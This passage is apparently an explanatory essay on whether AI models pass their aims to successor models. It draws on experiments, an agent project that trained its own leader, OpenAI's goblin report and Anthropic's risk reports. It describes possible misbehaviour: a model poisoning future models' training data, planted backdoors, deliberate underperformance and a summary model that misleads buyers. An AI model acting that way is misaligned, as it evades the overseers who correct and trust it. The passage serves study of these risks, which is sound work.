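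All of these were forced choices in a single written exchange. Hao and Ho trained each version once, so they don't know how much the results would vary with a different random seed. No model had tools, access to its own weights, or a real successor to train. One of the untrained models declined to choose in 42% of its answers about the successor's role, and the averages exclude those answers. The experiments therefore show what models choose when someone describes a successor to them, but not whether they would act that way during real work.

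### Agents that trained their own leader

AI Village is a project in which AI agents work together online. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes how the organisers asked GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a model that would lead them. The organisers wanted to see what values the agents would give it.

GPT-5.5 described the leader as a manager who would hand out tasks. The agents first trained a small Qwen model on a few dozen examples, but it could do little beyond sending a chat message. The organisers then told them to use the most capable model available, which was another copy of Kimi K2.6.

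The agents produced the training data by instructing the existing Kimi to behave like the leader they wanted and recording 22 of its answers. The new leader learned to give short, decisive orders. It directed the other agents for 20 hours over five days as they built a dashboard of the project's activity. They could have voted it out at any time, but they praised it throughout.

The agents showed no sign of using this opportunity to pass on lasting aims. They mostly tried to keep the training quick and cheap. In separate conversations, Gemini and GPT-5.5 advised against micromanagement, yet the agents trained a leader that kept issuing orders. A model's answers about leadership may therefore be a poor predictor of how a leader it helps to train will behave. This is also a reason for caution about Hao and Ho's written choices.

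This was a single run, and 22 examples can teach a style but are unlikely to teach a complicated aim. The existing Kimi and the new leader started with the same weights, which is when hidden traits pass on most easily. Nobody tested the leader for traits that weren't visible in the 22 answers.

### What companies report about deployed models

The companies' 2026 reports have shown no clear case of a deployed model passing an aim of its own to a successor, and the closest example is a habit of mentioning goblins.

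*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces how the habit of mentioning goblins spread through OpenAI's GPT-5 models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

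The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI explains that developers can reuse a model's rewarded answers for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit in the next round. OpenAI found many examples mentioning these creatures in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did.

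GPT-5.5 was not a fine-tune of an earlier model, so it can't have inherited the habit through weights. The reused answers are a likely cause, but GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the problem, so the same reward may have encouraged the habit again. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects. A favourite word is also a matter of style rather than an objective, since it doesn't bring about any outcome.

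Anthropic sees a possible danger that a model could pass its aims on to later models. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists six ways the model could set up later harm, including poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic thinks such poisoning is unlikely, mainly because the model probably has no tendency to do it. The company rates its data review and monitoring as only a weak safeguard.

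The argument therefore relies on knowing the model's aims. Anthropic found no evidence of coherent harmful goals in its tests, which included records of real work inside the company. It was moderately confident that the model would not attempt any of the six, but less confident than it had been about earlier models. It also acknowledged that no assessment can cover every situation, and that narrow behaviours, such as deliberately planted backdoors, are especially hard to find. A summary model that misleads only buyers would show this kind of narrow behaviour. In August, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

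Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 more often asks for ways to give input, such as being consulted on its successor's development. Open requests like this leave the decision with people, unlike secret changes to the training data.

### Whether inherited behaviour lasts

A teacher can shape its successors without having any goals for them. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will influence much more capable ones. Forethought calls the most direct route "direct inertia". A company trains its next model on the old model's successful answers and reasoning traces, which passes on some of the old model's attitudes along with its skills. What people write online about models such as Claude or ChatGPT could have a similar but weaker effect.

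People can also cause a model's behaviour to carry over to later models. Users get used to how a model behaves and object when it changes, which made it hard for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. Other companies build software that relies on models refusing harmful requests. If AI development became very fast, managers might keep the old behavioural rules for each new model because they had no time to write better ones.

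When companies select this training data for correctness rather than for the teacher's values, they protect against aims that lead to wrong answers. Anthropic makes a similar point that reinforcement learning on coding tasks works against a model's tendency to underperform deliberately. But a correctness check has no effect on aims that leave the answers correct. If a neutral teacher and a biased one both solve 90% of mathematics problems, their solutions pass the check equally often. A summary may have no single correct answer to check.

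Forethought also cites experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, the student picked up the teacher's fondness for a subject even though a filtering model had been told which subject to look for.

Another reply is that later training overwrites what a student inherits. Models do forget old skills when they train on new material, and in tests with several generations, most traits faded or stayed about as strong. But companies work hard to prevent forgetting. Pope describes a study in which a model kept almost all its performance on earlier tasks when its new training included just 1% of the old data. If some of that old data came from an earlier model, including it might also preserve that model's traits.

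Overwriting also works best on behaviour that someone has noticed. OpenAI could remove the goblins by dropping the reward and filtering the data because the word was easy to search for. Forethought expects narrow, visible behaviours to be easy to change and general attitudes to be harder. Further training on ordinary readers does not teach a student to change how it treats buyers.

Students can inherit good traits in the same way as bad ones. They have learned from a teacher's answers to refuse harmful requests, and well-behaved teachers have largely repaired misaligned students. A company that builds honesty firmly into one model might find it easier to build into the next. Forethought thinks companies can reasonably look for behaviour that would be good at almost any level of capability, such as honesty and impartiality, but would be unwise to put all their effort into this.

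It is hard to find behaviour that suits every future situation. Even accepting human correction, which many researchers consider essential in current models, might be unsuitable if, for example, a small group used obedient AI systems to seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also allows for the model's acceptance of correction to change. Forethought recommends that companies prepare training data and tests for alternative behaviour, so that they can change an inherited default quickly if they need to. It also advises extra care when models gain a new ability, because the first behaviour companies choose for it may be hard to change later.
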